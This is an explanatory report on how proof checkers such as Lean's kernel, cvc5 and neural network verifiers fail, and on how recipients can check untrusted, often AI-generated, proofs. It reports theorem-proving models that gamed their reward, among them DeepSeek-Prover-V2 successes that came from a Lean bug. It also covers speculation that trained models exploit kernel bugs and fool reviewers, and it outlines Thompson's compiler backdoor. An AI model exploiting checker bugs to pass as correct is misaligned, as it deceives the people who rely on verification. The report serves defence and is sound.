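The front end is the software between the user and the kernel. It can report success even when the kernel has not accepted anything.

In Lean versions before 4.20.0, an unfinished proof could look complete if it used `apply?`, a command that searches the library for a result that would finish the proof. Unfinished proofs normally contain a placeholder called `sorry`, and Lean warns the user about it. `apply?` could leave a placeholder behind while another error suppressed the warning, even though no theorem had passed the usual kernel check.

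Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, traced to this bug at least three claimed successes of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained to write Lean proofs. One was on miniF2F, a collection of competition problems, and two were on PutnamBench, which uses problems from a university competition. Nobody had done the simple check of confirming that the kernel had accepted a theorem with the required statement. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

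Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find and exploit any loophole that increases their reward. A prover can do this without intending to cheat, because training that rewards the message "success" rewards anything that produces that message.

*NanoProof* (2026) describes a similar fault in the Lean REPL, a program through which other software can send proof steps to Lean. The REPL originally did not have the kernel check what each step added to the proof, and it sometimes accepted proofs that Lean itself rejected. A later version rechecks the whole proof so far at every step, so the total time grows with the square of the proof's length. *NanoProof* proposes checking only what each step adds. Its prover also has Lean check every finished proof directly, so a mistake in the REPL cannot cause a false proof to be counted as a success.

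### Native evaluation

Native evaluation relies on compiled code returning the same results as the logical definition. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published a counterexample in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, using a Lean function that cuts a piece out of a string. For extremely large positions, the compiled function returned a different result from its definition. One such mismatch is enough to derive a contradiction. All stable Lean versions up to 4.33.1 were affected.

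Trail of Bits found the mismatch while trying out OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for code review. Lean's developers fixed a related memory fault about three hours after the report and the mismatch five days after it. That fix repaired one function, and native evaluation has no general check that compiled code agrees with the definitions.

The kernel had worked correctly, and a careful recipient would have rejected the proof. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and the list for this one included an axiom that native evaluation had added. But the list has not always been reliable. Carneiro (2023) showed in the discussion thread *soundness bug* that native evaluation could lead to a contradiction without any axiom appearing in the list. He proposed turning the mechanism into an axiom so that the list would include it.

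### Lean's record since 2022

Lean's developers kept the old kernel when they rewrote Lean for version 4, but they added features to it, some of them for speed. One of these is fast arithmetic for large numbers. If an arithmetic routine returns a wrong answer, the kernel accepts a false equation. The developers fixed a soundness bug in this arithmetic in 2022.

Most of the bugs from summer 2026 involved how the kernel handles definitions. The table lists the ones for which Lean's release notes name the finder.

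| Release | What the kernel failed to check | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Lean 4.32.1, 22 July | That "opaque" definitions contain no leftover variables | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Lean 4.32.2, 28 July | The types of some arguments in nested data types | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance; Kiran Gopinathan reported it |
| Lean 4.33.1, 21 August | That a generated recursor's type and computation rule agree | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models |
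| Lean 4.33.1, 21 August | Whether an expression that looks like data is really a proof | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models |

The first bug did not create a new danger, because only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program could already make Lean accept bad proofs in cruder ways. The second was more serious because it also affected people who followed the recommended procedure for untrusted proofs. It became widely known through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers.

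The last bug in the table came from treating an inconclusive test as a negative result. Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it must not let users extract data from a proof. Otherwise, two equal proofs could yield different numbers, which would then have to be equal too. The kernel therefore tests whether a value is a proof before allowing extraction. When the test was inconclusive, the kernel allowed the extraction. The repaired kernel rejects the expression instead.

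Lean 4.33.1 also fixed a memory fault, again reported by Selsam, in the software that the kernel runs on. Lean 4.34.0, released on 14 September, includes these repairs and the one for the string function. According to its notes, only a deliberately constructed input can trigger Selsam's three bugs. They matter to people who receive proofs from strangers, but not to those who check only their own work.

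After the Collatz affair, de Moura wrote, "This is going to keep happening," in a comment that Openwall (2026), a security site, reproduced in an advisory. He added that AIs are very good at exploiting soundness bugs in kernels.

### Verifiers that issue no certificate

Verifiers usually have far more code than a kernel, and without a certificate the recipient has to trust all of it. For example, a bug in the SMT solver cvc5, fixed in February 2026, caused it to report that a formula had no solution when it did have one. In a verification tool, "no solution" usually means that no error is possible, so a faulty program could have passed as safe. The software company TBTL found the bug while testing a tool that verifies programs for zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing beyond the truth of a claim.

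TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* reduces the problem to the equation 2*a* + *b* = 4. One solution is *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, but there would be none if *a* and *b* were bits, which can only be 0 or 1, because the left-hand side would be at most 3. The formula did not restrict them to bits, but the solver tested whether the total was too large before it tested whether the variables were bits. TBTL fixed this by moving six lines of code.

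A certificate would have had to justify the claim that *a* and *b* are bits, and no valid justification exists. A sound checker would therefore have rejected the certificate, even if nobody knew about the bug in the solver.

Errors in neural network verifiers are harder to notice because the correct answers are often unknown. In the 2023 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for such verifiers, Marabou reported proving every property in a benchmark of image classifiers. No other participant could find a counterexample, but the result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used.

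In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe this case and a way to catch similar errors. They trained 26 networks to misclassify chosen inputs while classifying nearby inputs correctly. This hides the counterexamples from the quick attacks that verifiers usually try first. They then removed any case in which a stronger attack found a counterexample, which left 206 hidden counterexamples. They also included ordinary queries so that developers couldn't assume every property was false.

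A verifier must have a bug if it reports that a property holds when the property has a hidden counterexample. A benchmark of such properties exposed bugs in three well-known verifiers: Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, which came first in VNN-COMP 2026. VNN-COMP adopted a version of the benchmark in 2025. The competition's report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), states that all of the benchmark's queries have counterexamples.

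For most other benchmarks, the organisers still have to compare the tools' answers with one another. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. If tools disagree about whether a property holds, the organisers accept the answer that it doesn't only if the tool that gave it supplies a valid counterexample. A wrong "holds" therefore earns 10 points as long as nobody finds a counterexample. A tool that guessed "holds" would gain points on average if its chance of being caught were below 1 in 16, however often it was wrong.

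Even a counterexample does not always settle which answer is correct, because computers round numbers. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits by a tiny amount, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. The 2026 competition required the input to meet the limits exactly. If the network's output missed the forbidden region by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but its counterexample could not be used to penalise another tool.

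### Why bug counts do not give a failure rate

It is unclear how to count soundness bugs. The notes for Lean 4.33.0 list twelve changes that make the kernel safer, describing five as fixes for soundness problems, one as a fix for a possible problem, and six as precautions or changes with no known effect on soundness. Lean 4.32.1 and 4.32.2 had already fixed two of the five. Only two of the five affect people who use comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs. Adding up the bugs in successive release notes can also count some twice, because the three highlighted in the 4.34.0 notes had already been fixed in 4.33.1.

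Even a perfect count would not give a failure rate, because nobody records the denominator, such as the number of false proofs that people have submitted. The number of known bugs also depends on how hard people have looked. More bugs turned up in Lean's kernel in July 2026 because people started to search it with stronger models, not because the kernel had got worse. Each bug they found and fixed made the kernel safer even though it added to the count of known bugs. Bug counts also cannot rank different systems. If two kernels have ten bugs each, people will probably find more in the one they search with stronger models or better hints.

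Ordinary use is also a poor guide to how a checker will handle an attacker's proofs. Suppose that a checker has accepted 300,000 proofs from honest mathematicians, and every theorem was true. A statistician could then be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100,000 proofs of that kind are false but accepted. But an attacker who knows of one soundness bug can choose a proof that exploits it and succeed every time. Test suites can miss such bugs too, because, as Carneiro notes, soundness bugs tend to occur where developers never considered that something could go wrong and have written few tests.

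For untrusted proofs, the effort needed to find the next exploitable bug would be a more useful measure. Lean's release notes name people and models that found the 2026 bugs, but do not report how much time or computing power the searches took.

### A bet on the next false proof

Two specialists have bet $256, to be paid to charity, on whether an AI-generated false proof will fool Lean experts within a year. The proof must claim a significant result and pass comparator. At least two experienced Lean programmers must examine and discuss it, and the flaw must go undiscovered for at least 48 hours. The flaw can be a soundness bug or a subtle mistake in the formal statement.

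A formal methods researcher with a background in cybersecurity expects AI models to exploit bugs in Lean. He argues that AI companies have strong financial reasons to train models on theorem proving, because a computer can mark the answers automatically. Reinforcement learning regularly produces models that exploit weaknesses in how they are marked, and he sees no reason why Lean should be an exception. He wonders whether OpenAI's models found some of the reported bugs while cheating during training, rather than in a deliberate search. As models improve, he expects their exploits to get past human reviewers as well.

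His opponent writes and reviews programs that extend Lean. He also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but he thinks experts would notice quickly. A false proof that gets past the kernel often fails when someone examines it another way. For example, the faulty definition behind the Collatz disproof causes an error if someone writes it out as ordinary Lean source code. Experts can also load the exported proof into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it without running any of the producer's code. He worries most about size, because a small trick could be hard to find in a hundred million lines of machine-written proof.

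The two therefore agree that checkers will accept more false proofs, but disagree about how long people will take to notice. The Collatz disproof supports the second view to some extent, since someone traced it to the kernel bug three days after publication, but any reader could see much sooner that something was wrong with it. A claimed disproof of a famous conjecture also attracts immediate suspicion. A proof that some company's controller is safe would be much less surprising, and its recipient may have no Lean experts to examine it.

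## How should a proof from an untrusted source be checked?

A recipient without Lean experts can still follow the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, which describes four levels of checking. How far to go depends on who wrote the proof. Honest authors want a valid proof but may make mistakes, while malicious code is designed to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system. In the manual, unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs count as malicious.

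Most safety proofs written by AI models would fall into the malicious category, because the recipient can't tell whether the model has learned to exploit a bug, and a review by the developer doesn't help a recipient who distrusts the developer. Putting a proof in this category doesn't imply that the model intends to cheat.

### Building a Lean proof runs the producer's code

Lean source files contain tactics and other programs, which run on the recipient's computer as soon as Lean builds the files. These programs can change other files, tamper with Lean itself or alter how it reads the theorem. A recipient who builds a producer's Lean files therefore runs the producer's code before checking the proof, whereas in Necula and Lee's protocol the recipient runs the code only after checking the proof.

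Adjedj and Ullrich (2023) discussed this danger in a forum for Lean users. Ullrich called it "inherently problematic for absolute soundness" to run such programs in the same process as Lean. Adjedj proposed letting the programs add definitions and theorems only through a function that has the kernel check each one first. This would stop the crudest tricks, but it relies completely on the kernel. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) gives a proof of 0 = 1 that uses only this function.

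### The four levels

| Level | What the recipient does | What this adds | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor marks | Looks for two blue check marks next to the theorem | Catches unfinished proofs of this theorem and honest bugs in tactics | The authors of all imported libraries are honest, checked their own statements and used no unsound axioms |
| Axiom list | Asks Lean which axioms the theorem depends on | Catches gaps and extra axioms in everything the proof uses | The authors of imported libraries are honest |
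| Replay | Runs the stored proofs through the kernel again | Catches programs that added theorems without a check, and errors in Lean's record of what the kernel accepted | The stored files are well formed, and nobody has compromised the computer or changed how Lean reads the statement |
| Comparator with an external checker | Writes the statement separately, builds the proof in isolation and has two kernels check it | Protects against actively malicious proofs and against bugs in a single kernel | The isolation holds, comparator works, Lean's logic is sound and no bug affects both kernels |

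Every level also assumes that the formal statement means what the recipient thinks it means.

The editor marks are enough for everyday work. They show that the kernel has accepted a proof from whatever the file and its imports declare, which may include an unfinished lemma or a false axiom. Trail of Bits published a screenshot that shows the marks next to its bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

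The axiom list would have exposed that proof. An ordinary theorem should depend on at most three axioms: `propext`, which makes two propositions equal if each implies the other; `Classical.choice`, which allows a choice from any non-empty collection; and `Quot.sound`, which concerns types made by treating some values as equal. If `sorryAx` appears, part of the proof is missing. But Lean produces this list after running the producer's programs.

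For the third level, a tool called lean4checker reads the compiled files left by the build and rechecks their contents with the kernel. The manual recommends using it routinely, as a deterrent against simple attacks. lean4checker doesn't check the format of the compiled files, so an attacker can supply malformed ones. It also runs only after the build, which is too late if the build has compromised the computer.

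Replay also uses the same kernel, so it may repeat the original check's errors. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* contains a false proof based on the equality-cache bug. Lean 4.33.0 and several earlier versions accepted it, and they generated the same faulty recursor when they replayed the exported proof.

Brossard's proof of 0 = 1 passes the first three levels in Lean 4.31.0. The kernel accepts it at its strictest setting, the axiom list is empty, and replay finds no errors. The manual recommends the fourth level for high-risk situations, such as proof marketplaces, competitions with large rewards and unaligned AI.

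### How comparator works

The organisation that develops Lean originally wrote comparator for the AIMO competitions, in which language models solve mathematical problems. In December 2025, *Does anyone use Comparator?* (Rute, 2025) called the tool "at best, a beta version" and encouraged people to test it. The manual now describes it as the gold standard.

Suppose a regulator wants a proof that a controller never drives a vehicle faster than 30 metres per second. The regulator writes a challenge file that defines the vehicle's speed and the states it can reach. The file ends with the theorem that the speed is at most 30 in every reachable state, and has a placeholder where the proof should be. The producer sends a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. According to the tool's documentation, Lean's *Comparator*, the check then proceeds as follows:

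1. Comparator builds the challenge in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can change on the computer, and exports the result.
2. It builds and exports the solution in the same way. This is the only step in which the producer's programs run.
3. It compares the two exports. The theorem's statement, and every definition that the statement depends on, must be the same in both.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only axioms on the regulator's list.
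5. It sends the exported solution through Lean's kernel. If the regulator has switched on this option, nanoda checks it too. Nanoda is a separate checker for Lean proofs, written in Rust by Chris Bailey.

The third step is needed because the producer could redefine "reachable" so that the vehicle never reaches any state. The theorem would then look the same but be trivially true. Comparator rejects such a file because the new definition differs from the original.

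Exporting also means that the final check doesn't run the producer's tactics or other programs. Comparator generally avoids loading compiled files because Lean copies them straight into memory, where a malformed file could do damage.

The guarantee depends on how the regulator uses the tool. The regulator must not have built the solution before running the tool, because the solution's programs could have changed the challenge file. Everything the challenge imports must be trustworthy, including any compiled libraries the regulator downloaded. The sandbox has also had a weakness, so the recommended command includes an extra restriction until a new version of Linux fixes the problem.

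Comparator also lets the recipient leave a definition for the producer to fill in. The regulator might leave the speed limit open and ask for a proof that the vehicle never exceeds it. A producer could then set the limit at a trillion metres per second and prove the theorem easily. Comparator would accept the proof, so the documentation says that someone or something else must always check such definitions.

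### A false proof that passed two checkers

According to the manual, the fourth level protects against bugs in some of the checkers but not all. That makes sense if a proof exploits one bug, since a checker without the bug should reject it. But in July 2026, a proof that exploited two bugs got past both Lean and nanoda.

It claimed to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that anyone who starts with a positive whole number and keeps halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, will eventually reach 1. skybrian-links quotes de Moura's account of what happened, which gives this timeline when combined with the release notes:

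- Around 21 July, nanoda received a fix for a bug that Jeremy Chen had reported.
- On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published the supposed disproof, which he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda.
- On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the kernel bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later and released Lean 4.32.2 the same day.
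- On 10 August, they released Lean 4.33.0, which added further checks to the kernel.

The bug in Lean concerned data types that contain themselves through another type, such as a tree that stores its branches in a list of trees. The kernel generates an auxiliary type to handle this nesting. If the outer type had a parameter that none of its fields used, that parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type. The kernel then never checked what the producer had supplied for the parameter, so the producer could supply something meaningless.

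Nanoda did check that place, so it would have rejected most meaningless expressions. But it had a different bug. An expression that extracts a field from a structure also names the structure's type, and nanoda did not check that the name was right. Kumar's proof had an expression with the wrong name in the place Lean did not check, so neither checker detected the mistake.

The two checkers had different bugs, so the manual's promise did not hold as worded. The more careful assumption in Comparator's documentation is that, with nanoda switched on, at least one of Lean's kernel and nanoda is correct, but in this case both were wrong.

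Lean's kernel now checks the arguments it used to skip. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* strongly recommends that anyone who might receive malicious proofs update nanoda as well. Updating nanoda would have been enough even before Lean was repaired, because nanoda's bug was fixed about four days before Kumar published the disproof.

Because an attacker needed two separate bugs, De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works as long as people keep both checkers up to date. This is a fair reading, but the second bug may not have been hard to find. Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that both bugs came to light in the same month, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report. If it had, the public report would have supplied half of the exploit. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the repair, suggests instead that models had become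 good enough to find both bugs. In that case, finding a pair of bugs will keep getting easier.

Lawrence Paulson responded on Machine Logic with the post *Why is it all in the kernel?* He wrote that, for all he knew, someone would find "a new and monstrous bug" in a proof assistant the next day. His title implies that Lean's kernel does too much, and that criticism fits both the Collatz bug and the equality-cache bug. Each involved something the kernel generates for itself when a user defines a data type. In Isabelle/HOL, code outside the kernel builds data types from simpler notions, and the kernel checks every step. A mistake in that code can make a definition fail, but it cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem.

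### When two checkers share a mistake

In August, a single bug let a false proof past Lean's own kernel. The bug, which Daniel Selsam had reported, was a faulty test for telling proofs from data. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)*, the nanoda kernel accepted the false proof too. Lean's kernel contained a second copy of the faulty test, which needed a separate repair.

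Nanoda either caught or was immune to each of the other attacks that Selsam reported, so a second checker is worth having. It is hard to estimate how much safety it adds, because people who write separate checkers for the same logic follow the same rules and may make mistakes in the same difficult cases.

The best-known evidence that separately written programs do not always fail independently comes from an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, without consulting each other. Knight and Leveson ran all the versions on a million random inputs. Most versions rarely failed, but several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

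A second checker can help much less if it shares mistakes with the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two checkers wrongly accepts 1% of bad proofs. If their errors are independent, both accept 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's errors come from a shared mistake. Both then accept 0.1% of bad proofs because of that mistake. Each also accepts another 0.9% for independent reasons, and these errors coincide in 0.9% of 0.9%, or about 0.008%. In total, both checkers accept about 0.11% of bad proofs, about 11 times the rate for independent errors.

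Neither figure holds against an attacker, who looks for a file that both checkers wrongly accept. Both figures describe bad proofs that arise by accident, much as Knight and Leveson's inputs were random.

Statistical independence doesn't prevent this either. The two bugs behind the Collatz disproof were unrelated, and a random bad proof would almost never have triggered both. Kumar's proof did because its construction combined them. A second checker adds only the work of finding another bug and a way to exploit both in one file. Some pairs of bugs may be impossible to combine, but nobody has published an estimate of how much work it usually takes to find and combine two.

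### Choosing a second checker

After the Collatz affair, Lean's developers promised to invest in more independent checkers. In February 2026, Breitner (2026) counted five separate checkers on the Lean Kernel Arena, a website that tests checkers for Lean proofs, and considered three of them serious and complete. By late November the Arena listed 36 entries, written in languages including Rust, Haskell, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX.

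The Arena runs each entry on 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases for which either answer is acceptable. Eleven entries, including Lean's official kernel, correctly judged all 247 proofs that have a definite answer. Nine accepted at least one invalid proof. Nanoda rejected all 97 invalid proofs, accepted 148 valid ones and declined two. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* notes that the Arena records any failure of nanoda as a rejection, so some of the 97 rejections could be crashes. This makes little difference to a recipient, who would not rely on a proof that crashed the checker.

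A good score shows that a checker avoids known mistakes. Anyone can download most of the tests, so developers can correct a checker until it passes. The invalid proofs include real exploits from the summer, but only because someone had found and reported them.

The entries are also not all independent of one another. Of the nine that accepted an invalid proof, six accepted the same one, which concerns a recursor for a nested data type. Two of those six, metalean-slow and metalean-fast, are variants of one program. Other entries, such as kefir and kefir-wasm, come from the same version of the same code, so agreement between them adds very little evidence that a proof is valid.

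A checker can inherit another checker's mistakes even if it has a different author and is written in a different language. Carneiro announced lean4lean in 2023 as a direct port of Lean's C++ kernel into Lean. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it probably shares some of the original's bugs and is "not really an independent implementation". Lean4lean did share the Collatz bug, which nanoda did not have, because it had copied the official kernel's treatment of data types.

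But a port does not copy everything. Nanoda and the official kernel shared a faulty test for proofs, which Lean's developers believe lean4lean does not have. If they are right, lean4lean would have given better protection in that case, although it is less independent of the official kernel than nanoda is. It is therefore safer to examine how a checker handles each difficult part of the logic than to classify whole programs as independent or not.

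Checkers also differ in how much of the export file they trust. The file includes some facts about each data type that a checker could compute from the rest. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes a kernel written from scratch that recomputes several of these facts instead of trusting the file, so a producer would gain nothing by falsifying them.

Running several checkers is practical, at least for proofs of the size that mathematicians write. The official kernel takes about 34 minutes of computing time to check Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, according to the Arena, which calculates the time from the number of instructions. Nanoda takes 16 minutes, and the fastest entry, nano-lean, takes 63 seconds.

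A recipient could use this variety to make an attack harder by choosing several checkers at random after the file arrives, so that the producer doesn't know in advance which ones will be used. This would not help against a mistake that all the checkers share.

A recipient who keeps the exported proof can also recheck it whenever someone repairs a kernel. Brossard recommends this to organisations that use Lean for security-critical work. A recipient who believed the Collatz disproof on 25 July could have discovered the mistake three days later by updating Lean and rechecking the proof.

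## Can the checker itself be proved correct?

Rechecking old proofs after each repair to a proof checker does not rule out bugs that nobody has found yet. Because the checker is itself a program, people can also try to prove that it has no soundness bugs, meaning that everything it accepts has a derivation in the logic. Testing cannot establish this, because the theorem covers every possible input file. The usual proof relies on an invariant.

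For an LRAT checker, the invariant is that if some assignment of true and false satisfies the original formula, then some assignment satisfies all the clauses the checker currently holds.

- It holds at the start, when the checker holds only the original clauses.
- Every accepted line preserves it. To prove this, the developers have to show for each kind of line that it cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.
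- No assignment satisfies the empty clause. Once the checker has accepted it, the original formula therefore has no solution.

The theorem covers only accepted proofs, so a program that rejected everything would satisfy it. Some correct proofs have to be rejected anyway. *Don't trust, verify* (Broekhoff, 2025) gives an example of two Lean expressions that are equal if and only if a given Turing machine halts. No program can settle all such cases, so Lean's kernel uses a stricter test of equality than the one its logic defines.

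### What Gödel's theorem rules out

Proving a kernel sound does not prove its logic consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what anyone can do about this. The theorem applies to any theory that contains enough arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check. If such a theory is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. A proof in Lean that Lean's logic is consistent would therefore be bad news, because only an inconsistent logic could supply one. (According to *Tactics for mechanized reasoning*, Gödel's theorem itself has a machine-checked proof in Isabelle.)

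The theorem does not rule out a proof in Lean that a Lean checker is sound. Such a proof shows only that the rules can derive whatever the checker accepts, and leaves open whether they can also derive False.

A consistency proof is also possible in a stronger theory. In 2006, John Harrison used HOL Light to prove that its own logic, minus the axiom of infinity, is consistent. That axiom asserts that an infinite set exists. To prove the full logic consistent, he had to add an axiom that provides a larger universe of sets. Carneiro's consistency proof for Lean 3 similarly assumes that very large infinite sets exist. Broekhoff reproduces Carneiro's explanation that this assumption is the best possible because Lean can construct models of set theory that contain any given finite number of these sets.

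Someone who doubts the stronger theory can ask for a proof that it is consistent, but that proof requires a still stronger theory, and so on without end. Kang and Kim accept this but consider proofs worthwhile because they replace a separate safety claim for each new program, supported only by tests, with a single claim that the theory is consistent. Logicians have studied that claim for a century.

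### The main verified checkers

| Checker | What it checks | What its developers have proved | How far down the proof goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| cake_lpr | SAT proofs in LRAT and an extension called LPR | If it accepts, the formula has no solution | Machine code |
| Candle | Proofs in HOL Light's logic | Every theorem it exports is valid | Machine code |
| MetaRocq | Most of Rocq's logic | The checker follows the rules, given an assumption about the logic | Source code, and part of its translation |
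| lean4lean | Lean's logic | First steps only, as of January 2025 | Source code |
| Metamath Zero | Logics that users define within a simple framework | Not yet the checker itself, as of 2022 | Machine code is the goal |

Developers often prove an algorithm correct and then turn it into a program with unverified tools. *Verified Propagation Redundancy and Compositional UNSAT Checking in CakeML* (Tan, Heule and Myreen, 2023) lists three sources of bugs at this stage: the tool that generates the source code, hand-written code for reading files, and the compiler. Tan, Heule and Myreen closed all three gaps in their checker, cake_lpr, by writing it in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. The proof assistant HOL4 checked the whole argument.

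In *Verified LRAT and LPR Proof Checking with cake_lpr*, Tan, Heule and Myreen explain the resulting theorem line by line. The theorem assumes that the program runs on an x64 processor set up in the standard way. Under that assumption, the program never crashes, although it may run out of memory. If it prints "s VERIFIED UNSAT", the formula file contains a formula with no solution. This conclusion doesn't depend on what the proof file contains, so it holds even if an attacker wrote that file.

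The theorem also covers the code that reads the formula. Tan and colleagues proved that whenever a program writes a formula in the standard format, cake_lpr reads the same formula back. A recipient can have cake_lpr print the formula it read from a particular file.

All this slows a checker surprisingly little. On a proof with 9.5 million steps, cake_lpr took 44 seconds and an unverified checker written in C took 9. On another set of problems, with proofs in the LPR format, cake_lpr was about ten times slower than unverified C code. Verified checkers therefore need not be as slow as the Imandra checker for neural network proofs, which was about 2,000 times slower than its C++ counterpart.

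Recipients can also divide a large proof among several computers. With 128 parallel threads, cake_lpr checked one proof in 60 seconds instead of 65 minutes. Tan and colleagues proved that the combined result is correct if the separate runs use the same files and cover the whole proof. The program compares short MD5 fingerprints of the files to catch mix-ups. Tan and colleagues did not prove that MD5 is secure, and attackers have long been able to construct different files with the same MD5 fingerprint.

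According to CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking*, the annual SAT competitions use cake_lpr to check solvers' answers and a related checker, cake_pb, for constraints involving sums of true-or-false variables.

In *Candle* (2025), Abrahamsson, Kumar and colleagues apply the same approach to an entire proof assistant. Candle is a copy of HOL Light that runs on CakeML. Every theorem it exports is valid in higher-order logic, even if the user loads a malicious script.

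But the guarantee about exports covers only what Candle's kernel writes to a special output channel. Any script can still print "False is a theorem" to the ordinary output. According to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, the special channel also leads there unless the user redirects it. Without redirection, real theorems and forged text appear in the same place, so a recipient of an untrusted script should redirect the channel before running it.

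A correctness proof also lets developers add features to a kernel safely. HOL systems usually derive every calculation from basic rules, which is slow. Candle's developers added a fast calculation function to the kernel, which made some calculations several orders of magnitude faster, and extended the soundness proof to cover it. Lean's developers added fast arithmetic to their kernel without such a proof, and in 2022 they had to fix a soundness bug in that arithmetic.

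Rocq's logic is more complicated than HOL Light's, and its developers had been finding about one critical kernel bug per year. In *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues wrote a new type checker for Rocq, in Rocq, and proved that it follows the formal rules. They had to assume that every calculation in the logic ends, because proving this in Rocq would also prove the logic consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Their checker omitted Rocq's module system and one of its forms of polymorphism. The project, now called MetaRocq, has since verified a translation from Rocq programs to an intermediate language of the OCaml compiler, but the rest of that compiler still has to be trusted.

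Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean partly to prove theorems about it. It can check all of Mathlib and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. In January 2025, Broekhoff listed a machine-checked version of Lean's type theory and a soundness proof for the kernel as future stages. The soundness proof depends on Carneiro's unproved conjecture that every expression has essentially only one type.

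Metamath Zero, also by Carneiro, uses a much simpler logic and file format, so that a proof of its checker's correctness can eventually cover the machine code. In 2020, he reported that it checked the main Metamath library, a large collection of mathematics based on set theory, in under 200 milliseconds. He had also formalised its proof rules and a model of x64 processors in Metamath Zero itself, but as of 2022 nobody had proved that the checker people run follows those rules.

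### The layers below the checker

Even a verified checker depends on other software and on hardware. *Trust*, a guide for Lean users, lists the compiler, the library for large numbers, the operating system, the firmware and the processor. It also mentions cosmic rays and magnets on the hard drive.

Kanabar (2023) counted only two general-purpose compilers with a proof that covers every stage of translation. They are CompCert, which compiles a language like C, and the CakeML compiler. Neither compiles C++, the language in which Lean's official kernel is written. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) describes such a proof for Pancake, a language for low-level software whose compiler reuses parts of CakeML's. The proof establishes that the machine code has exactly the same observable inputs and outputs as the source program, as long as it has enough stack memory.

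**The runtime** is the supporting code that manages memory while a program runs. Lean's runtime counts the references to each object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. According to Lean's notes for version 4.33.1, the count had only 32 bits, so an attacker could create enough references to make it overflow. The runtime could then free an object that the kernel was still using. If the attacker's data then occupied that memory, the kernel would treat it as the original object, and the attacker could use this to get a proof of False accepted.

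The attack needed at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The references alone would fill about 17 gigabytes if each takes 8 bytes and the count overflows after about 2.1 billion references, as a signed 32-bit number does.

The attack went through the Lean runtime. It involved no flaw in Lean's logic and didn't require a bug in the kernel's own code. A soundness proof for lean4lean's source code would not rule out such an attack, because lean4lean runs on the same runtime. Nanoda, which doesn't use that runtime, was immune.

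Lean's kernel uses the GMP library to calculate with large numbers. GMP versions before 6.3.0 contain bugs that can make Lean accept false results in rare cases. Lean's portable Linux releases had included version 6.1.2, but Lean 4.33.1 requires 6.3.0 or newer. It also limits each number to 128 megabytes by default, or roughly 300 million decimal digits, because people have used GMP less with larger numbers. A checker that doesn't use GMP would catch these errors, but one that uses the same old version could repeat them. CakeML avoids this dependence by using its own large-number arithmetic, which its proof covers.

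The theorem about cake_lpr assumes that the operating system delivers the file the user asked for. An attacker who controls the operating system could give the checker an easier formula, and the checker would correctly report that this formula has no solution. The code that connects Candle to the operating system is written in C, and users need an ordinary C compiler to install Candle.

CakeML's proofs are about mathematical models of processors, and real chips can differ from those models. In 1994, Thomas Nicely discovered that Intel's Pentium gave slightly wrong answers to some divisions. In 2019, Lööw, Kumar and colleagues ran CakeML programs on a simple processor whose design they had also proved correct. That proof covers only the design, so it doesn't rule out a manufacturing fault.

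A recipient can guard against many accidental faults in these lower layers by repeating the check on a computer with a different processor and operating system.

### Thompson's attack and Wheeler's reply

A deliberate attack on the compiler is harder to find than an ordinary bug. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described one in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His example was a secret password for the Unix login program, but the same method would work against a proof checker:

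1. The attacker adds a rule to a compiler's source code. Whenever the compiler translates the proof checker, it inserts code that accepts any file containing a secret marker.
2. The attacker adds another rule. Whenever the compiler translates its own source code, it inserts both rules into the result.
3. The attacker compiles this version and then deletes both rules from the source code.

The source code of both the checker and the compiler is now clean, but the compiler binary still contains both rules and passes them on to every new version of itself. Reading the source code will not reveal the attack, and recompiling everything will not remove it.

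David A. Wheeler's reply is called diverse double-compiling. The recipient needs the suspect compiler, its source code and a second compiler that can translate that source code:

1. Use the second compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source code. This produces a new compiler.
2. Use the new compiler to translate the same source code again.
3. Use the suspect compiler to translate the same source code.
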